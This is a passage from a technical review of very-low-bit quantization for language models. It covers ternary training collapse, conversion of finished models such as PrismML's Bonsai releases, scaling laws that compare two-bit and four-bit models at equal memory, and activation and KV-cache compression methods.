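
Models that had not yet collapsed were then trained at a fixed learning rate, to separate the effect of a low rate from that of a falling one. All eight runs at 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴ collapsed, after 170 to 410 further passes over the data. Runs at 4 × 10⁻⁴ or above stayed stable. A low rate was therefore enough to cause collapse without any decay. Three collapsed models did not recover after 250 passes at a safe rate.

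This suggested a warmup-stable-decay schedule as a remedy, which keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in the last 10%. It spends about 23 passes in the dangerous range, compared with 230 for the cosine schedule. The next table gives the capacity of the 25-million-parameter models in bits per parameter.

| Weights | Cosine schedule | Short final decay | Change |
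|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.720 | 1.644 | −4% |
| 8 bits | 1.593 | 1.684 | +6% |
| 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.229 | +23% |
| 3 bits | 0.551 | 0.898 | +63% |
| Ternary | 0.155 | 0.412 | +166% |

The short decay barely changes the result for 16-bit or eight-bit weights, so a developer who copies a schedule that works for those formats could badly underestimate ternary training. Veldanda found a similar problem when switching from full precision to ternary weights late in training, as ParetoQ had done. The switch helped only with a learning rate about ten times the earlier peak. At an ordinary fine-tuning rate, it looked 15% worse than using ternary weights throughout training.

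The collapse came from a single attribute, the birth month. The collapsed 25-million-parameter models still predicted everything else about as well as before. None of the ternary models of that size had learned the month, so its gradient never shrank toward zero, and the output-layer weights for the 12 months kept growing. In one run, the largest score for a month rose from 431 to 11,879, and the model became almost certain of months that were right no more often than chance.

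Changing the data confirmed this. Removing the month, or making it predictable from the person's first name, prevented the collapse. Replacing the whole birth date with an unrelated tag with 12 possible values, which the models could not learn, brought the collapse back. In models trained from scratch, cutting the output layer's learning rate tenfold also prevented the collapse.

The smallest figures in the first table are therefore misleading as a measure of forgotten facts. Models of this size have 24 parameters per person. In one collapsed model, the loss on the month had risen by 6.7 bits per person, which lowers the capacity score by about 0.27 bits per parameter. The score had fallen by 0.22, from 0.34 to 0.12, so the increased loss on the month is enough to explain the drop. A second measure of capacity, based on compression, showed no drop. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how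 much of the collapse is lost knowledge.

Even with the short decay, ternary models kept only 26%, 24% and 25% of the 16-bit capacity at 10, 25 and 50 million parameters. The study doesn't explain the remaining gap, but the share is roughly constant across sizes, as the study said it would be if there were a ceiling. The study therefore shows that instability made ternary weights look worse as models grew, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling at about a quarter of 16-bit capacity. It is also unknown whether real text contains values that trigger the same collapse.

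### Converting a finished model

Converting an existing model to ternary weights reuses training already done on billions of tokens and takes much less compute than training a ternary model from scratch, but the model's stored facts are hard to preserve. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar fine-tuned one of their 16-bit models into ternary form, it lost about 90% of its knowledge within 25 passes over the data, then settled at roughly the level of ternary models trained from scratch.

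RoleQ, Knittel and colleagues' method, mostly avoids retraining the weights. It first fits the scale more closely to the weights. For the four weights in the earlier example, the best codes are still 1, 0, 1 and −1, but the best scale is 0.633, the mean magnitude of the three weights with nonzero codes. This scale reduces the squared error from 0.19 to 0.14.

RoleQ also changes which weights share a scale. The layers of a language model pass information through a running vector that some matrices read from and others write to. Formats usually give each row of a matrix its own scale. RoleQ does that for matrices that read from the vector, but uses one scale per column for those that write to it, so that each scale belongs to a single unit, such as a neuron. In Qwen3-14B, this change alone raised the score on the knowledge test MMLU from 25.4%, about the level of guessing, to 38.5%.

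The full method converts Qwen3-8B-Base to 1.59 bits per weight in a few GPU-hours, including a short stage that adjusts the scales to match the original model. The MMLU score falls from 77 to 47.6, compared with 26 to 35 for earlier methods that used similar compute. Giving the most sensitive units a second set of ternary weights raises the score to 62.8 at 2.16 bits per weight, recovering about half of the loss while adding just over half a bit per weight.

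Retraining the weights should help more, if the training runs long enough. Malik and colleagues retrained the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B with ternary weights on 72.4 million tokens, or about one token for every ten parameters. On MMLU, the ternary model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions. To test whether the model still had the knowledge but failed to output it, they trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the last layer's activations. The classifier was right 43.8% of the time for the original model and 26.2% for the ternary model, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the ternary model seems to have lost the facts tested.

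The same model did much better on other tasks. After fine-tuning, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 89.8% accuracy, about 96% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues also report that it kept an average of 77% of the original's performance on ten benchmarks. That average overstates how much performance it kept, because they included only tasks on which the ternary model had done clearly better than guessing. They attribute the losses partly to the short retraining, but the experiment can't separate the effect of short retraining from that of the format.

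### PrismML's Bonsai models

PrismML, a company that grew out of a Caltech research team, makes the strongest claim of parity. In July 2026 it released a converted 27-billion-parameter model, which PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes as the first of its class to run on a phone. According to the summary page *Bonsai 27B*, the ternary version took up 5.9 GB and kept 95% of the original's average score on 15 benchmarks. A one-bit version was 3.9 GB and kept 90%, with the largest loss in tool use.

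In September, PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported that a new ternary version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B retained 98.2% of the original model's average score (83.9, compared with 85.4). The new version again uses ternary weights throughout the language model and takes up 5.9 GB, compared with about 54 GB for the original in 16 bits. Scores fell by 3.1 points in vision and 2.7 in knowledge and reasoning, but by less than one point each in mathematics and coding.

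Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Bonsai 2 27B* that this nearly matches the 98.7% retention PrismML lists for a common 17.6 GB four-bit version. A 9.4 GB two-bit version kept only 84.1%. But Qwen3.8 27B may be unusually easy to compress. When Balın rounded it to two bits with a trellis code and no further training, it lost less than a point on zero-shot tests.

Cornelißen wrote the day after the release that nobody had independently checked the 98.2% figure. Some early users doubted it, and one pointed out that the benchmarks left out long tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps.

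Bartlett (2026) soon published an independent test, *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*. It used 47 requests to an AI agent, each requiring the model to choose a tool, a mode and a scope. The ternary model got all three right on 12 requests, and a four-bit version of the same original model did so on 19. The two chose the right tool equally often, and the ternary model was slightly better at choosing the mode. It was worse at choosing the scope, which often depended on noticing a reference to something earlier in the conversation. With 47 requests from one person's software, the test is only weak evidence about which abilities the ternary model loses.

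PrismML published better evidence in November, when it released an improved version. *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* compares both versions with the original on longer tasks, most of which were not included in the 98.2% figure.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (harder software tasks) | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
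| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| τ³-Bench (conversations with tool use) | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |

On these five benchmarks, Bonsai 2 kept 67% of the original model's average score. This drop confirmed the concerns of users who had asked about long tasks, and it had not been visible in the earlier average.

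Bonsai 2.5 kept 94%. It has the same file size and still uses ternary weights, so most of Bonsai 2's failures on long tasks came from its training rather than its format. PrismML says it worked specifically on long sequences of tool calls and on Bonsai 2's excessive thinking and repetitive loops. Qwen3.8 27B did not receive that additional training. If it would have improved as well, the ternary weights reduce performance by more than 6%.

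## Whether a larger low-bit model beats a smaller four-bit one

The comparisons so far have mostly been between a low-bit model and a higher-precision version of the same model, and the low-bit version was usually somewhat worse. A buyer with a fixed amount of memory needs to compare models that take up the same space. Two-bit weights take half the space of four-bit weights, so a two-bit model can have twice as many, and models with more parameters are usually better. This is the strongest argument for going below four bits, because it can hold even if every bit removed makes a given model worse.

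4 GB of memory holds 8 billion four-bit weights or 16 billion two-bit weights. Block scales at a quarter of a bit per weight would bring the first model to 4.25 GB and the second to 4.5 GB. The larger model is better if doubling the number of weights improves quality more than removing two bits from each weight reduces it.

### Effective parameters

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits. They trained 465 language models at widths from three to 16 bits and found that N weights of P bits each do about as well as a smaller number of full-precision weights:

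N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)).

The constant γ measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding. The share in brackets rises steeply over the first few bits and then levels off near 1. The predicted loss is A/N_eff^α + B/D^β + E, where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants.

An appendix gives γ as 2.67 and adds an offset of 0.30 to the exponent, so the share becomes 1 − e^(0.30 − P/2.67), which is 70% for four-bit weights and 36% for two-bit weights. The four-bit model with 8 billion parameters then has 5.6 billion effective parameters, nearly equal to the 5.7 billion of the two-bit model with 16 billion parameters.

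Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, fitted the same formula to newer runs that went down to one bit. Their format gives each matrix its own set of values, which software chooses by clustering the weights. They got a γ of 3.32 and used no offset. The table applies both fits to 4 GB of weights, not counting scales.

| Bits per weight | Parameters in 4 GB | Effective parameters, Kumar and colleagues | Effective parameters, Maskey and colleagues |
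|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 4 | 8 billion | 5.6 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 3 | 10.7 billion | 6.0 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 2 | 16 billion | 5.7 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 1 | 32 billion | 2.2 billion | 10.0 billion |

The two fits nearly agree at eight and four bits but diverge below four. Kumar and colleagues trained nothing below three bits, so their last two rows are extrapolations. Maskey and colleagues did train one-bit and two-bit models, but their formula partly determines the answer in advance. Because it has no offset, halving P removes less than half of the effective share for any value of γ, so the fewest bits must come out best. With an offset, the best width can fall between the extremes, and Kumar and colleagues' constants put it at about 2.7 bits. The law in *1-Bit Wonder* is therefore weak evidence for one-bit weights, and the models the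 group later trained are better evidence.

### Heavily trained models

Kumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for models that are in 16 bits until training ends. Rounding the weights afterwards raises the loss in proportion to

D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59).

Each bit removed multiplies the increase by 5.4. Doubling the training data multiplies it by 1.4, and doubling the parameters divides it by 1.3. Past some amount of data, further training makes the rounded model worse even while the original keeps improving. A tentative explanation is that a heavily trained model holds more information in its weights, so the same rounding error does more harm. In models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect becomes noticeable at about five bits. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter.

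If both models in the example had the same training data, rounding the larger one to two bits would add about 23 times as much loss as rounding the smaller one to four. On these figures, the larger two-bit model is the worse choice when models are rounded after training, at least with GPTQ, the rounding method used for the fit. Better methods weaken this conclusion. For example, Balın's three-bit trellis code lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on zero-shot tests by less than a point.

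Scaling laws for quantization-aware training differ on the effect of more data. Kumar and colleagues' formula has no extra penalty for training on more data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), add a penalty that grows with the amount of data and shrinks with the number of parameters. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues, in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), object that this penalty eventually outweighs every other term, so the predicted loss would rise without limit as the data grew. In their own law, which they fitted to 757 runs at Apple, more training always lowers the loss, but a low-bit model can still fall behind the same model at full precision after enough tokens. Larger models can train for longer before that happens.

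Dremov and colleagues fixed both memory and training compute, found that the best bit width falls as the compute budget grows, and confirmed this with further runs. The likely reason is that doubling the parameters at fixed compute halves the number of training tokens, which leaves too few unless the budget is large. This should favour low-bit weights at the companies that spend most on training.

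However, one term in their law depends only on the bit width, so neither more parameters nor more data can reduce it. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, which lacks this term, a fixed multiple of the parameters always makes up for the missing bits. If the term is real, the larger two-bit model stops winning beyond some size, because extra parameters help less and less while the loss from using fewer bits stays the same. The largest models in the Apple study had 2.2 billion parameters, too few to show where that size might be.

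The results above concern weights alone. Kumar and colleagues put the best width at seven to eight bits for training with weights, activations and attention all in the same short format. *QuEST* (2025) lowered that to four bits with a more stable training method, rounding both weights and activations. Four bits did slightly better than three and clearly better than every wider format. This result is more relevant to arithmetic width, and it gives no reason to go below four bits.

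### ParetoQ's comparison of one to four bits

In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the best training method at each bit width and compared the results, rather than fitting a scaling law. They took already trained models and trained them further with rounded weights. Three-bit and four-bit models stopped improving after about 10 billion tokens of this further training, and models with fewer bits after about 30 billion.

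At three and four bits, the weights changed by 10% to 20% of their original size, and the models nearly recovered their full accuracy. At two bits and below, the weights changed by about 40%, and accuracy levelled off below the original. Liu and colleagues interpret the smaller changes as compensation, in which each weight shifts to a nearby value to cancel rounding errors, and the larger ones as reconstruction, in which the network forms a new representation of what it had learned. On this reading, a two-bit model has to relearn part of what the original had learned, which fits the finding that rounding alone works much worse at two bits than at three.

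When Liu and colleagues compared models by size in memory, ternary, two-bit and three-bit weights performed about equally, and all three generally beat four-bit weights. One-bit weights did worst. A two-bit model with 1 billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher than a four-bit model with 600 million, while using less memory. Two other models in their results had equal weight memory. The one with 1.5 billion parameters at two bits averaged 61.8% on eight common-sense tests, and the one with 1 billion at three bits averaged 61.3%.

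Low-bit models look their best on common-sense tests, so their lead over four-bit models might not hold on harder ones. Liu and colleagues did find the same ranking on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but they ran no long reasoning tests.

### A one-bit model with 31 billion parameters

In the most direct test, Maskey and colleagues trained three models, each with about 7.8 GB of weights, from scratch on the same 150 billion tokens, then fine-tuned all three to follow instructions.

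| | 4 billion, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval Instruct (programming) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Mean of 11 accuracy tests | 38.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| Training tokens per parameter | 38 | 13 | 5 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

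Most of the gain from trading bits for parameters came by four bits. Going from 16 bits to four raised the mean by almost nine points, while going from four to one raised it by little more than one point and lowered results in mathematics and instruction-following.

The one-bit model also took about 2.6 times as much compute to train as the four-bit model, because it had 2.6 times as many parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. The same compute could have trained the 12-billion-parameter model on nearly 400 billion tokens, which might well have improved its result by more than 1.3 points. All three models were also trained on very little data for their size, so it is unclear how the comparison would turn out after the much longer training that commercial models get.

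The label "one-bit" also understates the storage the model needs. The model takes 7.8 GB for 31 billion parameters, or two bits per parameter, because the embeddings and the output layer stay in 16 bits. Storing the embeddings in fewer bits could improve the one-bit model's results. Liu and colleagues found that four-bit embeddings gave more accuracy than 16-bit ones for the same total size, and the change would free the most room in the one-bit model.

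### How many facts fit in a parameter

Extra parameters ought to help most with knowledge, since every stored fact takes up some capacity. Paudel and Sheshappanavar cite Allen-Zhu and Li's measurement that ordinary models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A one-bit weight can hold at most one bit, so even a one-bit model that used all its capacity would need about twice as many parameters to store as much knowledge as a 16-bit one.

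At equal memory it would have 16 times as many, so this ceiling rules out very little. Knowledge per bit of storage is a more useful figure, and dividing Paudel and Sheshappanavar's best results for 25-million-parameter models by the number of bits per weight gives a rough estimate of it.

| Weights | Knowledge per parameter (bits) | Knowledge per bit of storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.72 | 0.11 |
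| 8 bits | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| 4 bits | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 3 bits | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Ternary, perfectly packed | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Ternary, in two-bit slots | 0.41 | 0.21 |

By this measure, shortening the weights helps down to four bits but not below. The last row matters in practice because software often stores each ternary weight in a full two bits. Sukthanker and Cameron found this in one of PrismML's small ternary models, which uses 2.15 bits per parameter.

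Paudel and Sheshappanavar didn't train one-bit models. If one-bit weights used a quarter to a third of their capacity, as the ternary and four-bit weights did, a one-bit model would need about four to five times as many parameters to match a four-bit model's knowledge. Equal memory allows four times as many, so the one-bit model would tie or lose slightly, which fits the near-tie on MMLU between the models with 12 and 31 billion parameters.

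These models are very small, so the figures might not carry over to large ones. But the gap between training in a short format and rounding into it afterwards is much larger. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded finished 16-bit models to four bits, the best method kept 0.17 bits per parameter. At three bits, none of the methods they tried kept a measurable amount.

### Speed at equal memory

Even if the larger model is better, it may take longer to run. The times below are for the Google accelerator from the earlier examples, multiplying in 16 bits. They leave out scales, attention and caches.

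| Tokens processed together | 8 billion four-bit weights | 16 billion two-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 ms | 4.9 ms |
| 30 | 4.9 ms | 4.9 ms |
| 60 | 4.9 ms | 9.7 ms |
| 240 | 19.5 ms | 39.0 ms |
| 2,048 (a long prompt) | 166 ms | 333 ms |

With up to 30 users, the larger model takes no longer than the smaller one because the chip spends its time reading 4 GB in both cases. With 60 or more users, or with any long prompt, the larger model takes twice as long because it does twice as many multiplications. A chip that multiplied two-bit weights twice as fast as four-bit ones would remove this difference.

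In practice, the extra parameters slowed generation even for one user. Maskey and colleagues' one-bit model generated text 23% more slowly than their four-bit model, although the two were about the same size in bytes. They attribute this partly to unpacking the weights and partly to the activations of a model with more parameters. Liu and colleagues' two-bit routine for NVIDIA's H100 multiplied very large matrices 1.24 times as fast as a four-bit routine, although halving the bytes could have doubled the speed. At that rate, a two-bit model with twice as many weights would take about 1.6 times as long per token as the four-bit model. Better software or a decoder on the chip could recover some of the lost speed, but neither would reduce the number of multiplications.

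Mixture-of-experts models might avoid the extra multiplications that a larger model usually needs. A developer could halve the number of bits in each expert weight and double the number of experts, while the router still picked the same number of experts for each token. The model would have twice the parameters in the same memory but do no more multiplications. Most of the large four-bit models on the market are mixture-of-experts models, so this may be the most promising way to trade precision for parameters. Kumar, Maskey, Liu and their colleagues all worked with dense models, in which every token uses every weight.

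### What a frontier-scale test would have to measure

The largest model in these comparisons has 31 billion parameters and was trained on five tokens per parameter. A decisive test would compare two-bit and four-bit mixture-of-experts models with the same file size, counting embeddings and scales, and the same training compute, each trained on at least several hundred tokens per parameter. It would need several sizes of each to show whether the loss from using fewer bits shrinks as models grow, as in Kumar and colleagues' formula, or levels off at a fixed amount, as in Dremov and colleagues' formula.

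The scores should come from long reasoning, tasks with many tool calls and questions about obscure facts, where low-bit models have lost the most accuracy. Cost per solved problem would be a better measure than cost per token, because a rounded model may write longer chains of thought. The test should also use the batch sizes of a busy service. At those sizes, a dense two-bit model with 16 billion parameters costs about as much per token as a four-bit model of the same size, which is probably more accurate. The case for the two-bit model then rests on the 4 GB of memory it saves.

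## Why activations and key-value caches are harder to shrink than weights

A larger two-bit model needs extra multiplications, and a chip can make up for them only by multiplying shorter numbers faster. This requires shrinking the activations as well as the weights. In attention, the model computes both operands of each multiplication as it runs, and one of them comes from the key-value cache.

### Rounding in advance and rounding on the spot

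Software can round a model's weights before the model runs, which leaves time to rotate them, search through many candidate roundings and train the model further to recover lost accuracy. An activation is computed for one token in one layer while the model runs, and the chip must round it within microseconds. According to *FAAR* (2026), models often still perform well when only their weights are rounded but usually lose a lot of accuracy when their activations are rounded too, because activations change with every input and include extreme values.

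The usual way to round activations is therefore very simple. *PLoQ* (2026) describes a common four-bit scheme in which all the activations of a token in a layer share one scale. The chip finds the largest and smallest activations, divides the range between them into 15 equal steps and rounds each activation to the nearest step. Huang and colleagues point out that even this can be slow if a separate program does the rounding, because the activations then make an extra trip to memory and back, which can use up much of the time that four-bit multiplication saves. Developers avoid the trip by building the rounding into the multiplication program.

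Trellis codes make three-bit weights nearly as precise as FP4, but they are too slow for encoding activations. In a simulation of Amazon's Trainium4, Balın measured 69 million encoded values per second with the full 16-bit state and 4.6 billion with a ten-bit state. A prompt of 2,048 tokens has about 17 million activations at the input of an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix. Encoding them would take 3.6 milliseconds at the faster rate, whereas the Google accelerator in the earlier examples does the whole eight-bit multiplication in 0.7 milliseconds.

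### One outlier in a block of 16

Suppose a block of 16 activations contains one value of 12 and 15 values between −1.4 and 1.8. To reach 12, FP4 needs a scale of 2, so it can represent 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±12. A two-bit grid of −1, 0 and 1 needs a scale of 12.

| | The 16 values |
|---|---|
| Original | 12, 0.3, −0.7, 1.1, −0.2, 0.9, −1.4, 0.4, 1.8, −0.6, 0.1, −1.0, 0.6, −0.3, 1.3, −0.8 |
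| FP4 | 12, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 2, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1, −1 |
| Two-bit | 12, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

FP4 roughly preserves ten of the 15 small values, while the two-bit grid rounds all of them to zero. Using the fourth code to space four values evenly from −1.4 to 12 would more than double the squared error, because none of the four is close to zero. A smaller scale would represent the 15 small values better but reduce the 12 to about 1.

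A block's total error can understate this damage. The outlier accounts for 92% of the block's sum of squares, so the two-bit grid's squared error is only 8% of that sum, even though the grid loses every value except the outlier.

Outliers do similar damage in real models. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) measured the rounding noise in the activations of Qwen3-8B. With INT4, the signal-to-noise ratio was below 10 decibels in nearly all layers, so the noise had more than a tenth of the signal's energy. In some early layers the ratio fell to 5 decibels, where the noise has about a third of the signal's energy. Plain four-bit activations can thus be noisier than carefully rounded two-bit weights, since the best two-bit format that rounds each weight separately has an error of 11.8% of the signal's energy on Gaussian data.

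### Rotations, smaller blocks and mixed widths

Applying a Hadamard rotation to the example block, with its values in the order shown, spreads the 12 across all 16 positions, contributing 3 to each. Fourteen of the rotated values lie between 2.5 and 3.9. The next table gives the block's total squared error, with an exact scale in every case.

| Format | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
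| FP4 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| INT4 (−7 to 7) | 4.07 | 0.39 |
| Two-bit (−1, 0, 1) | 12.15 | 10.35 |

Rotation reduces INT4's error tenfold but doubles FP4's, because FP4's fine steps are near zero and rotation moves the values away from there. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that integers beat NVFP4 only after rotation. The two-bit grid barely improves. A wider rotation would help it more, since the outlier, spread over 4,096 values, would contribute only 0.19 to each. But rotation can at best make the data look Gaussian, and two-bit rounding is coarse even for Gaussian data.

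An outlier affects fewer neighbouring values when blocks are small, so rotation then helps little. In Chen and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, rotation lowered the ratio of the largest value to the root-mean-square value from 12 to 5.8 when a whole row shared a scale, but only from 2.4 to 2.1 in blocks of 16. These figures are upper quartiles for weights, activations and gradients together.

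The figure of 2.1 allows a rough estimate of the error in three-bit activations. Rounding to an evenly spaced grid gives a mean squared error of about a twelfth of the square of the spacing. In a typical rotated block of 16, that is 0.8% of the signal's energy for four-bit integers from −7 to 7, and 4% for three-bit integers from −3 to 3. Three-bit activations in small blocks would therefore be less noisy than the plain INT4 activations in Qwen3-8B, but about five times as noisy as four-bit activations in the same blocks. With an eight-bit scale per block, each three-bit activation would take up 3.5 bits.

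A third remedy is to mix bit widths. PLoQ describes ResQ, which uses sample text to find the directions, or combinations of activations, that carry the most energy. ResQ keeps the eighth of directions with the most energy in eight bits and the rest in four, for an average of 4.5 bits. PLoQ itself chooses 224 directions in advance and adds 32 more for each prompt, because the dominant directions can differ between prompts. This per-prompt computation adds time to prefill, the phase that shorter activations are supposed to speed up.

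### How narrow activations have become

Accuracy tends to stay steady as activations are reduced to about six bits, then drop below that. *ResCom* (2026) kept the rounded weights of Llama-3-8B fixed and varied only the precision of the activations. Perplexity was 6.50 at 16 and eight bits, 6.55 at six and 7.71 at four. ResCom's correction for rounding errors lowered the four-bit perplexity to 7.15, reversing slightly less than half of the increase. Using six-bit activations reduces accuracy only slightly here, but NVIDIA's Blackwell multiplies six-bit numbers no faster than eight-bit ones.

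Storing weights in very few bits makes a model more sensitive to low-bit activations. *BWLA* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models with one-bit weights. When earlier methods also rounded the activations to six bits, scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell to about the level of guessing, and scores in programming and grade-school mathematics fell to zero. BWLA's own method kept about 94% of the performance it had with unrounded activations.

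Training helps here too, as the ternary BitNet models illustrate. BitNet b1.58 used eight-bit activations. BitNet a4.8 reduced many of them to four bits but kept eight for some intermediate results with strong outliers. BitNet v2 then applied a Hadamard transform to those results so they could also use four bits.

Four bits, or 4.5 counting scales, is the narrowest activation width with good evidence for large models. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, which lost at most one point on any benchmark in NVFP4, and from Inkling 2 Small, which used four-bit activations in its expert layers throughout training.

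Three bits is possible, since QuEST's three-bit models did only slightly worse than its four-bit ones. But chip designers have little reason to build a multiplier for a format that doesn't improve the result at equal memory, unless the multiplier is much faster.

Researchers who push the other numbers lower tend to leave activations at four bits. *Few Bits, One Law* (2026) sets a goal of two-bit weights, four-bit activations and a two-bit cache. In its tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the weights had to be trained for two-bit precision. Rounding them to two bits after training, using a rotation method called QuaRot, raised perplexity from 7.7 to 330 even with 16-bit activations. The model was already useless at that point, and four-bit activations raised perplexity further, to 670.

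### Why keys are more delicate than values

The chip writes each cache entry once and reads it again for every later token, so it can spend more time rounding cache entries than activations. But the entries depend on the user's text, so software can't prepare them in advance.

Keys and values also need different treatment. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) notes that keys have large outliers in fixed channels (the same positions in every token's key), while values vary more mildly. Giving each key channel its own scale keeps an outlier channel from reducing the precision of the others. Each scale then covers many tokens, so the software has to wait for a group of tokens before it can round their keys. The values within one token can share a scale, so the chip can round them as they arrive.

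Errors in keys and values also have different effects. The model gives each token a score, s, by taking the dot product of its key and the current query and dividing by a constant. The token's share of attention is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens, so an error of 1 in its score changes its share relative to the others by a factor of about 2.7. An error in a value affects the output only in proportion to the token's share, and random errors in many values partly cancel.

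Suppose a text has one relevant token and 4,000 others that all score zero. The relevant token needs a score of 8.3, the natural logarithm of 4,000, to get half of the attention. If rounding the key lowers this score by a tenth, the token's share falls from 50% to 30%. With 128,000 other tokens, it needs a score of 11.8, and the same relative error reduces its share to 24%. Real scores vary more, but the example shows how long texts can make a model more sensitive to errors in keys.

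Keys often share an offset, a part that is the same for many tokens. Subtracting one fixed vector from every key leaves numbers with a smaller range, which are easier to round. This shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, and because attention uses the exponential of each score, the shares of attention don't change. Huang and colleagues describe this smoothing as common in low-bit caches for text and video.

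Cache errors also last longer than activation errors. An error in an activation directly affects only the token being processed, but the model rereads an inaccurate key or value at every later step. The resulting attention errors change the next layer's activations, which in turn change the keys and values of later tokens. When a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens before answering, earlier errors therefore affect the entries it keeps adding to the cache.

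### From KIVI to the two-bit caches of 2026

KIVI, published in 2024, introduced the combination of per-channel scales for keys and per-token scales for values, and applied it at two bits. KVQuant, also from 2024, used unevenly spaced levels and stored the largest outliers separately in full precision. According to Huang and colleagues, it preserved accuracy well enough at about three bits to reach contexts of 10 million tokens.

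KIVI's two-bit figure excludes the scale and offset it stores for every 32 values. If each takes 16 bits, together they add one bit per value, which increases the size of a four-bit cache by 25% and a two-bit cache by 50%. *PackKV* tested several models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and found that KIVI could not reliably keep 95% of the original accuracy at two bits.

TurboQuant, from researchers at Google, rotates the entries at random and then rounds each one to levels chosen for the resulting distribution. The researchers reported no loss of quality at 3.5 bits per value and a slight loss at 2.5. Finn (2026) calls the method "somewhat controversial" in *Speculative KV coding* and warns more generally that users of lossy compression discover what they have lost only if their tests cover it. When the chip maker AMD adapted TurboQuant for its MI355X accelerators, it built a four-bit version.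 AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* describes running it with MiniMax-M2.5, a 230 GB mixture-of-experts model.

Several 2026 methods improve on KIVI and TurboQuant's approach. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *FlagRot* that rotation flattens the spiky parts of a key but can create a new peak in a part that was already flat, so their method rotates selectively. At 2.5 bits per value, its average divergence across 12 models was 0.0124, compared with 0.0187 for KIVI. Both figures lie between those for Llama 3.1 8B with four-bit and three-bit trellis-coded weights. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, FlagRot scored 2.9 points higher than KIVI at 128,000 tokens.

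*WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rotation with separate transforms for keys and values, computed from sample data. At two bits, it matched or beat OSCAR, another rotation-based method, on every model and task tested. Both methods may still perform worse than an unrounded cache.

The strongest claim for caches with very few bits per value comes from *SealKV* (Balın, 2026), which compresses them with trellis codes. It leaves the newest tokens uncompressed until they fill a block, then encodes the block once. Before encoding, it subtracts the offset that neighbouring tokens share in each channel. Adding the same subtraction to three existing methods raised the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by up to 32 points on retrieving information from a text, so a poor choice of offset may explain many earlier failures.

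SealKV has no meaningful loss at three bits or more. At two bits, it makes the cache 6.6 times smaller than in 16 bits, which works out at 2.4 bits per value. Its smallest loss at that width was 0.37 points, on Qwen3-14B. With texts of 64,000 tokens, peak decoding throughput was 2.81 times as high with a four-bit cache as with a 16-bit one, and 3.44 times as high with a two-bit cache. Going from four bits to two therefore made decoding only 22% faster, although the memory saved could still serve more users or hold longer texts.

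Bit-width labels are even less exact at one bit. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that NovaKV, a one-bit method, actually uses 1.375 bits per key entry and 1.25 bits per value entry. These figures exclude the codebooks, as well as the first and most recent tokens, which stay in full precision.

Commercial systems compress the cache less aggressively. Huang and colleagues cite a loss of under 1% for NVIDIA's NVFP4 cache, which takes up about half the memory of an FP8 cache. Huawei advertises that *KVarN*, its add-on for a popular serving program, allows three to five times the context of a 16-bit cache at the same accuracy. That corresponds to roughly three to five bits per value if the cache fills the available memory in both cases.

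DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash stores its main cache in a variant of NVFP4, a four-bit format, with a scale for every 16 channels that brings the average to 4.5 bits per entry. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a marginal loss of accuracy and a long-range cache of 890 bytes per token, or less than 1 GB for a million tokens. That is 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed per token. Shortening entries from 16 bits to 4.5 accounts for only a factor of 3.6. Most of the reduction came from storing fewer entries, for example by letting several layers share a cache. In a model designed this way, there is little reason to risk accuracy by moving from 4.5 to 2.5 bits, because doing so would save at most 0.4 GB per million tokens.

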